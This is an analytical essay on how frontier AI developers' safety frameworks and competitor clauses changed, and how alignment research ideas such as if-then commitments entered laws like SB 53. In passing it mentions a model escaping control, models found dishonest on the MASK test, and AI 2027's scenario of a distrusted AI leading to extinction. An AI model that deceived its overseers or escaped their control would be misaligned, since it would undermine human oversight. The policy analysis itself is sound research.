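| OpenAI | In a similar case, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards", under several conditions | No |
| Google DeepMind | Its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" | Yes |
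| Meta | A model is critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Yes |
| Microsoft | It compares a model's abilities with existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" | Yes |
| Amazon | It asks what help a model gives beyond "publicly available research or existing tools" | No |

The first three provisions concern other developers' safeguards. The last three only compare a model with what people can already get, which might include a rival's model. Coders should treat the two groups separately, because a company can reasonably ask whether its model adds any danger without planning to match the least careful competitor.

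OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. The company would have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubt that any company could apply such a clause reliably. The company would need to know that the rival's model was as capable as its own and had weaker safeguards, but developers struggle to assess even their own models and safeguards. It would also have to show that total risk would not rise. Total risk might stay the same if a terrorist could easily switch to the rival's model, but bad health advice harms more people as more users receive it. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, a second could double the risk.

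Small concessions can also compound. If ten companies each make a change that raises total risk by 5 per cent, and each judges that increase acceptable, together they raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

None of the six provisions meets the coding table's rule for a race story, because none treats relative speed as decisive. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind rivals, but note that no framework openly gave this as a reason. Anthropic openly gave this reason four months later.

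### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that would keep the risks acceptable. Readers understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026.

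Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version and found that only nine survived without material change. Fifty-six were weaker, gone or relocated, and four were stronger. Including 26 additions, there were 86 material changes. Anthropic's explanation ran to more than 14,000 words but did not address 67 per cent of the changes under the strict reading, or 31 per cent under the lenient one.

The explanation did cover the most important change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have paused training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place. Version 3.0 has no such general promise. Anthropic did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

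Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the new approach to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

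This is a real example of the hybrid story described earlier, and the "every story" rule counts it as both race and safety. A researcher using the "main reason" rule would record only safety and conclude that the company's largest retreat from its promises had nothing to do with a race.

Competition was also only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the change. It wrote that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but those tests could not settle whether the risk was high. Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and future security standards that no company could meet alone. One such standard, from the research organisation RAND, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible".

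Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now includes the following three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while the lead lasts |
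| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race against a careless rival. In that case, Anthropic does not promise to delay but would "strongly consider" a pause. If risks from other companies' models were a major part of its justification for going ahead, its board and an oversight trust would have to approve. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

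The company's defenders, including Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argue that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky added that it had been easy to get the opposite impression. Anthropic's earlier policies support this argument. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened this to any case in which a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk. So Anthropic overstated the change when it wrote in version 3.0 that its earlier policy had applied "without regard to" other developers.

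In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund describe what did change. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its commitments on future ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that an actual pause would have been a believable warning because Anthropic would have had to sacrifice something, while a report in which it admits high risk and then justifies a release will attract much less attention. They add that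 if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the revision more favourably. They accept that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with a model, though the company still largely evaluates itself.

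The race argument would explain some of the 56 weaker commitments better than others. A company that pauses could lose its lead, so fear of rivals is a plausible reason to drop a promise to pause. Keeping a list of worrying capabilities takes almost no effort, and no rival would gain from it. If competition drove the revision, commitments that could delay a release should have weakened much more than simple administrative ones. Zhu has released the coding sheet, so a researcher could test this by sorting the 69 commitments by how much each would be likely to delay a release.

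Anthropic's later actions complicate the story. On November 10, 2026, it told US regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by its overall progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had said the day before that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

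Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic paused general release, so the weaker written promise did not lead directly to less cautious conduct. But this was a smaller step than pausing training, which the old policy had covered. Amodei still argued that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the same essay, he proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. He used the race argument while asking for more restraint, as some legislators had that autumn.

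### Whether race arguments and weaker promises go together

Anthropic's case can't show whether developers that worry about rivals weaken their promises more than others do, because that comparison requires revisions both with and without a race argument. Of the 12 revisions that Zhu traced, four added or broadened a competitor clause, according to Williams and colleagues or Zhu, and the table lists these first. "Weaker" includes commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated, and the last column leaves out additions.

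| Revision | New or broader clause recorded? | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Weaker share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | Yes | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | Yes | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | No | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
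| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | No | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | No | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | No | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| xAI, February 10 to 20, 2025 | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | No | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | No | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | No | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |

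Across the four revisions with such a clause, 87 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 60 per cent across the other eight. Excluding xAI's ten-day revision, which contained a single change, the four have the highest shares of weakening changes among the remaining 11. If the clauses were unrelated to weakening, that would happen by chance one time in 330.

This calculation overstates the support for the race explanation because it treats the four revisions as independent, although Anthropic wrote two of them. If each company counts once, OpenAI and Anthropic still rank first and second of seven, but DeepMind ranks sixth. A random ranking would favour the explanation at least this much about one time in five.

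The clauses are also part of the outcome they are supposed to explain. A new clause that lets a company relax its safeguards is itself a weakened commitment, so the researcher should exclude it from the outcome before comparing revisions, though this would change the totals only slightly. It is harder to tell whether the clause is related to the other changes. For example, OpenAI dropped a firm commitment to give outside researchers and governments access for testing, and its clause about rivals does not account for that change.

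The "No" entries are also uncertain because Williams and colleagues finished their work before six of those eight revisions appeared, and some of the six may contain clauses that nobody has recorded. The sample also lacks DeepMind's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0, which Zhu did not trace. It would have been a very useful case because Williams and colleagues found that DeepMind first made some of its safeguards depend on other companies in version 2.0.

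A stricter test would count only revisions that a company explained mainly by its rivals' conduct. Only Anthropic's third version clearly qualifies. It has the second-highest share of changes that weakened commitments among the 11 revisions, but a revision picked at random would rank at least that high about one time in five.

xAI presents a different problem because it published no account of any of its four revisions. About two thirds of its changes to existing commitments made them weaker. In December 2025, for instance, the company accepted models that were dishonest in fewer than half of cases on a test called MASK. Six months later it had replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. xAI may have been worrying about competitors, but a coder can't tell. Recording "no race reason" for a company that gave no reasons would make the race explanation look weaker than it may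 be.

Revisions do not always loosen a framework. DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 each strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57. But Meta also changed its rule for models that reach its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". One such change may matter more than a dozen new promises about procedure. Because a simple count gives every commitment equal weight, a study should also score how much each one could restrict a release.

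Several other causes could produce the same pattern:

- **Cost.** Anthropic met its current security standard at what it called reasonable cost, but expects the next levels to be far more demanding. A company with no rivals might also abandon a promise that had become too expensive.
- **Unworkable thresholds.** Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Developers wrote their first frameworks before they had tried to apply them, so early versions probably contained many rules that failed in practice.
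- **New legal duties.** California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Microsoft explained its slower reviews by regulatory obligations, and Anthropic moved some commitments into a compliance document. xAI published a new version two days before the law took effect, and most of those changes were additions or strengthenings.

The legal explanation can therefore account for both stronger and weaker commitments. Across all 12 revisions, 78 per cent of changes weakened commitments before SB 53 took effect and 72 per cent did so afterwards, a difference too small to attribute to the law.

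A study would need about 76 revisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points, but developers had made only 19 labelled revisions by September 2026. This estimate, 2 × 7.85 × (22/10)², uses the standard deviation of the shares in the table, which is about 22 points when xAI's single-change revision is left out. Comparing commitments within each revision, according to how much they could delay a release, is likely to give an answer sooner.

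### Whether companies keep joint pledges

If companies weaken their promises because they fear rivals, they should find it easier to keep promises that their rivals have also made. Developers have signed several joint pledges, but compliance with most of them is hard to check.

| Pledge | Companies | Main promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | Testing before release, protection of model weights, sharing information about risks | None for most |
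| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its limits | February 2025 for the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | None in the original terms reported |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10, with six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

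*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 pledge using public evidence. On average, the companies earned just over half the available marks, and they did far worse on protecting model weights. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't publish the details could still score low on that measure.

The Seoul pledge gives a clearer result because signatories promised a specific document by a specific date. Twelve of the 20 signatories are in Zhu's corpus. By Zhu's dates, 11 of them had published something by the end of the Paris summit on February 11, 2025. Six of those 11 published in the last nine days, and xAI published only a draft. NVIDIA followed six days after the summit. The deadline evidently mattered to these companies, though the other eight signatories have no framework in the corpus.

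Publishing a framework was easier than keeping the signatories' other promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company set its own limits and could revise them. All seven developers whose revisions Zhu traced had signed, and signing together did not stop them from weakening commitments afterwards. This is some evidence against the idea that a shared promise is enough to solve the collective action problem. It does not test what would happen if companies had to meet the same limits and someone checked that they did.

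The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also left enforcement to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

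The Paris Call followed on November 9. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. The companies set no common limits on risk, and they promise outside testing only "where appropriate", which lets each signatory decide when it is necessary. On Zhu's ladder, that qualified promise ranks below a plain "will".

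Companies sometimes do better with goals they set alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose that goal, called it achievable and judged the result itself, so meeting it is a much easier test than keeping to a limit that could stop a release. The audits in the White House accord may soon provide a better test, with outside auditors due by December 31.

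## Tracing how alignment researchers' arguments enter policy

Alignment researchers proposed safety frameworks, companies later wrote them, and legislators then required them. This order alone doesn't show that the researchers influenced the laws, because legislators could have reached the same rules through older laws, company lobbyists or their own reaction to events. Crediting or blaming the alignment field requires tracing an argument from one document to the next and ruling out those other routes.

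### Four kinds of trace

Researchers can look for traces of an argument in wording, citations, people and institutions. They should decide in advance what evidence would count against influence, because anyone who searches hard enough will find some connection between almost any two documents.

| Trace | What to record | What would count against influence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | The earliest dated use of a distinctive phrase; long runs of identical words | The phrase was already common in law, or both texts copied a third |
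| Citations | Who cites the work, for which claim, and whether the citing text adopts anything from it | The citation is one entry in a list of resources, or officials had settled the policy before the work appeared |
| People | Witnesses, advisers, reviewers and staff who change jobs, with dates | Officials already held the position when they chose the adviser |
| Institutions | Funding, fellowships, template documents, official bodies | Governments without the connection adopted the same policy |

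*Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes the usual way to search for shared wording. The researcher starts with an organisation's model law, collects many bills, and runs a program that finds passages in common. A match proves little by itself, because two bills that share a paragraph may both have taken it from a third. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* that most bills derive from other bills or copy them outright. The civil liberties group ACLU (2026), working with Brown University, found the same pattern in 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions.

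How much a match proves depends on how often it would turn up anyway:

strength of a match = chance of the match if the researchers influenced the text / chance of the match if they did not

Suppose, as an invented example, that "catastrophic risk" appears in 90 per cent of the AI bills that alignment researchers influenced and 60 per cent of the others. The phrase is then 1.5 times as likely to appear in an influenced bill, so finding it in a bill would raise a 50 per cent estimate of influence to 60 per cent. If "responsible scaling" appears in 30 per cent of influenced bills and 1 per cent of the others, the ratio is 30, and finding that phrase would raise the same estimate to 97 per cent. Not finding "catastrophic risk" would lower the estimate from 50 to 20 per cent, while not finding "responsible scaling" would lower it only to about 41 per cent, because most influenced bills lack that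 phrase too.

In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared the AI guidance that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico have written for schools with guidance from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. These phrases overlap, so one copied passage of 1,000 words produces 991 of them, and six or seven passages of that length could account for the total. A program that compares the meanings of sentences also found 88 near-identical sentences. Wyoming had used TeachAI's template word for word.

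The states also cited one another 61 times. They used only eight of these citations to acknowledge taking something specific, such as a model policy. The other 53 were in footnotes, reference lists and lists of resources, so counting every citation as an adoption would overstate the borrowing more than sevenfold.

Officials can also use research without citing it. *From Evidence to Impact*, a study of diabetes treatment guidelines, found many "hidden" citations, which credit research in the text without a formal reference, and many "token" citations, which list a reference that the text never credits. Still, citations in policy documents are rare enough to be worth recording. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found that policy documents had cited only 3.9 per cent of more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019.

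Much research reaches officials second-hand. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 10,000 AI policy documents with over 1.6 million links to research articles. They classify about 94 per cent of the pathways as indirect, meaning that a policy document cited another policy document that had cited the research. That share partly reflects the counting method, because a ministry that cites one long report acquires an indirect link to every article in the report's bibliography, whether or not anyone at the ministry read them.

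Trends in policy citation data also need careful interpretation because Overton, a widely used database of policy documents, detects references between documents only when it has already indexed the cited document, and it covers few from before 2009. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) notes that this may help explain why newer documents appear to cite other policies more often.

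*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) traces people by identifying who wrote 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. A small group of scientists who often co-authored papers dominated the citations. A familiar name on a witness list may therefore show only that officials keep consulting the same people.

Citations and contributor lists can also point to different influences. Of the 22 education departments that credited contributors, 21 cited a non-profit but only seven listed one as a contributor, so a study of contributors alone would have missed most of the non-profits' role. A study of institutions would have to account for the ties between them. Code.org, another of the most cited non-profits, helped launch TeachAI, so the two are not independent sources of advice.

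### If-then commitments, from evaluators to SB 53

"If-then" commitments have the best-documented path from alignment research into law. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or stop work.

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published the first company policy built on this idea. In it, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous capabilities, for originating the broader framework. The group, now called METR, published its own explanation a week later. Someone who relied on the publication dates and missed the acknowledgement would wrongly conclude that ARC Evals had followed Anthropic.

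METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) divides such a policy into five parts. Limits are the test results that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe. Protections are the safeguards in force, and evaluation is the procedure for catching warning signs early. Response means being prepared to pause if the protections fall short. Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the developer kept its commitments. Researchers can use these five parts to judge how much of the original proposal remains in later texts.

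METR also wrote that it had been consulting several parties. A footnote cites a press release from a California state senator, a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic's announcement. This is strong evidence of early contact with officials, but METR revised the page on October 26, 2023, so a researcher would need the original version to know whether the footnote was there in September.

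The British government soon called the idea "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes the government's support and calls the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

The idea of graduated safeguards partly predates the alignment field's proposal. Anthropic loosely modelled its risk levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter laboratory rules for more dangerous organisms. A legislator who knew those rules could have arrived at a similar approach for AI without reading anything by an alignment researcher.

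The table follows the "if" and the "then" through the main texts.

| Date | Text | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | METR's proposal | Dangerous capabilities pass a limit | Improve protections or pause |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | A model reaches the next safety level | Meet that level's standards or pause training |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Risks exceed limits that the company sets | Do not develop or deploy the model |
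| June 2025 | California's expert report | Describes companies' thresholds without setting any | Recommends disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | A model reaches a risk tier that the company defines | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | The company's own thresholds | Publish the framework and comply with it |

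Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints passages from the code and from SB 53 beside the companies' own wording. Under the code, companies are to set measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This closely resembles METR's idea of limits and is much more specific than a general duty to be careful.

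The promise to pause did not spread as widely as the other commitments in company safety policies. By METR's count in December 2025, all 12 published policies included safeguards for deployed models and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds. This duty doesn't require a company to add a promise to pause if its framework lacks one.

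*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is a good test of how the idea reached legislators, because Senator Wiener drew on it for SB 53. In this expert report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that many companies have published frameworks with thresholds that "will trigger concrete, safety-focused actions", and that only time will show whether the companies follow through. They also quote Anthropic's definition of a dangerous level of help with weapons, including its example of someone with an undergraduate science degree. A text-matching program would correctly flag the definition as Anthropic's, but Bommasani and colleagues use it as evidence that models are becoming more dangerous and do not propose it as a legal standard.

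A search for the word "threshold" would be less reliable because the word has two meanings with different origins. In METR's proposal, a threshold is a limit based on what a model can do. In the report's advice on legislation, thresholds mostly determine which developers a law covers, using measures such as computing power or number of users. Computing thresholds were already in Biden's 2023 executive order.

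The report lists 24 people who reviewed its draft. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Helen Toner of CSET have all worked on severe risks from AI. The list also includes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of catastrophe forecasts, and many legal scholars. It shows who had a chance to comment. To find out whose comments mattered, a researcher could compare the March 2025 draft with the final June version, which has a section on feedback and changes.

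Bommasani and colleagues based much of the case for disclosure on the history of other industries, including tobacco companies that suppressed research and energy companies that knew about climate change from their own studies. Those examples would support disclosure rules for almost any powerful industry. The frameworks that SB 53 regulates, which set capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, can be traced to the evaluators with some confidence. The law's main remedy, publication, comes at least as much from ordinary consumer protection and the bargaining that followed the veto of SB 1047 as from the evaluators.

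Williams and Freund go further and call company frameworks a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The texts above support this claim as far as the contents of the laws are concerned, but they don't establish that California would have passed no AI safety law without the frameworks. Both Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as does one of the report's reviewers, so they are well informed but also have a stake in the subject.

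### One term, three meanings

The term "catastrophic risk" appears in both alignment researchers' arguments and legislation, but its meaning changed between the two. In 2023 Anthropic used it for cases in which a model directly causes "large scale devastation". The California law needed a threshold that a court could apply. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives that threshold as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

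In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now states that its use of "catastrophic" does not follow any statutory definition. The company means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under Californian law but fall far short of Anthropic's meaning, a difference that a phrase-matching program would miss.

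According to IAPP, a Massachusetts bill reproduces the text that California adopted, while most similar bills in other states add provisions. A researcher should count the Massachusetts bill as evidence of California's influence rather than METR's, because its sponsors could have copied the text without having heard of METR.

Tracing people can also mislead. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing and language of its 2023 page, and he later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the rewrite did not keep the general promise to pause. A network diagram would show a strong connection between the two documents and miss their most important difference.

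Part of the explanation may be that METR designed the idea to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A forum post for readers concerned about AI risk was titled *RSPs are pauses done right*, while Anthropic assured its customers that the policy would not disrupt its products.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) had recommended this kind of coalition two years earlier. It borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Such an agreement makes a policy easier to adopt, but it leaves supporters without a shared view of which parts they can give up.

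### Safety writing that joined the race story

METR's 2023 proposal already allowed a developer to continue past its limits if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. So alignment researchers, as well as company lawyers, helped to write the first competitor clauses. Stix and Maas had warned in 2021 that public accounts of AI were drifting towards competition and "arms races", and that other groups might establish that view first.

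Three later works linked warnings of catastrophe much more closely to rivalry with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China, with a large enough lead to leave time for safety, and predicted a government project to build it.

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, and recommended combining that deterrent with chip controls and domestic chip-making. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Americans, fearing a close Chinese rival, keep using an AI system they have reason to distrust. In one of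 its two endings, humanity dies out.

Officials seldom name alignment researchers' works in public. The clearest exception is Vice President Vance, who said in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He took the rivalry that *AI 2027* presents as the route to disaster and used it as a reason to doubt a pause. But he did not connect the work to a particular policy, and he had dismissed safety worries in Paris two months before it appeared.

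*Situational Awareness* may have influenced the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024, five months after it came out. Both used the Manhattan Project comparison, but Sam Altman had reportedly used it with intelligence officers in 2017, so the commission could have taken it from elsewhere. The commission's drafts, or interviews with its staff, would be better evidence of influence than the shared metaphor. Not everyone in the safety field welcomed the recommendation, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that such a project would provoke China.

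That work recommended tracking where advanced chips are, and in May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on exported chips. This idea was also older. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published a detailed proposal for security features on chips, so someone who began the search in 2025 would credit the wrong text.

The most direct official use of this group's work came later and supported the opposite position, when Kokotajlo warned Senator Hawley's subcommittee about the race in September 2026. The invitation to testify does not show that the argument changed Hawley's mind, since he had been criticising AI companies for years.

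On this evidence, the three works helped officials and commentators talk about superintelligence and China together. The evidence that they changed a specific American policy is weak, because the chip controls of October 2022 came before all three, and each later match between their arguments and policy has an earlier source or another plausible explanation.

### What people cite when they comment on AI rules

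Public comments on proposed rules leave an unusually full record of who cited what, and when. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 US federal requests about AI. It used a language model to extract the sources they cited, checked the output against 101 human-annotated documents, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

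At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mainly cited websites. This fits poorly with the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least through comments. Companies may behave differently in private meetings, lobbying and testimony.

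About 56 per cent of the 779 commenters cited work from their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them supplied 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. A regulator who saw the same institute's papers in several comments could easily mistake one organisation's repeated self-citation for wide agreement.

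In Tran and colleagues' results, 40 per cent of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with about 16 per cent for businesses. These results do not support the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, papers released before peer review, which made up 64 per cent of their research self-citations. That figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

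Across all commenters, preprints made up 41.9 per cent of citations to research. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5 per cent later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet, and some of the rest were too recent to have done so. Alignment researchers publish much of their work as preprints, so their findings can reach regulators before reviewers have examined them.

Tran and colleagues say this share closely matches a result from a 2025 study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. They describe that study as finding that preprint citation in AI policy documents rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. The match is probably a coincidence, because *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier version of the study, examined academic papers, not government documents. It searched an academic database for papers with the keywords "AI" and "policy",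 then counted the share that cited at least one preprint.

The share of papers that cite at least one preprint is different from the share of citations that go to preprints. If a paper has 40 references and each has a 1.3 per cent chance of being a preprint, the chance that at least one is a preprint is 1 − 0.987⁴⁰, or about 41 per cent. So 40 per cent of papers could cite a preprint even if preprints made up little more than 1 per cent of references. The search could also have picked up technical work, because in machine learning "policy" is a standard term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Unless Suh and Byrne changed the design, their figure reflects what scholars cite and is little evidence of what officials read.

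The comment study's source categories also make alignment research hard to trace. The study sorts sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. METR's 2023 proposal, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are all web pages, so citations to them would probably count as websites, along with news stories and company blogs. A study of the alignment field's influence would need a separate list of the field's important posts and reports.

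The study also cannot show whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the 40 requests have not led to rules. Tran and colleagues review an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

### Capture or expert advice

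In October 2023 *Politico* reported that a programme backed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics thought a funded network was pushing its own priorities inside government, and feared that the licensing rules it favoured would protect the largest AI companies from new competitors.

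Oldenburg and Papyshev object to the content of the advice. They argue that people who warn of extinction favour control by experts and push wider democratic debate aside, and that treating superintelligence as inevitable narrows the choice of policies. The three manifestos they analyse can show which options were left out of the texts, but not which ones officials stopped considering. Tran and colleagues summarise another critique, that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

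The opposing view is that expert advice normally works this way. Stix and Maas point to the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals, cultivated officials at home and scientists in the Soviet Union, and helped to prepare the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Few people would now call that capture. Stix and Maas are not neutral about such communities. Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time, Maas worked at a centre for research on existential risk, and both openly wanted AI policy scholars to gain influence by acting together.

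The history of if-then commitments offers some support both to critics who say catastrophe warnings serve the AI industry and to those who disagree. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. Yet SB 53 relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, much as the critics would have predicted. Some of the largest companies, however, spent heavily to stop both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if catastrophe warnings reliably served the industry. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, so anyone claiming capture needs to name the company that gained and the provision that helped it.

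The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, argues that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. The same standard should apply to the safety network. Its funding and contacts are well documented, but they show only an opportunity to influence policy. An official who already feared AI might have sought out a fellow with the same concern.

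The fellowships could provide a fairer test if more offices ask for fellows than the programme can supply. A researcher could compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked but did not get one, looking at the bills each sponsored before and after the placements. If the offices with fellows moved further towards catastrophe-related bills, that would be evidence of influence. To call it capture, the researcher would also need to show that the fellows' advice served their funders when the evidence or the public interest supported different advice.

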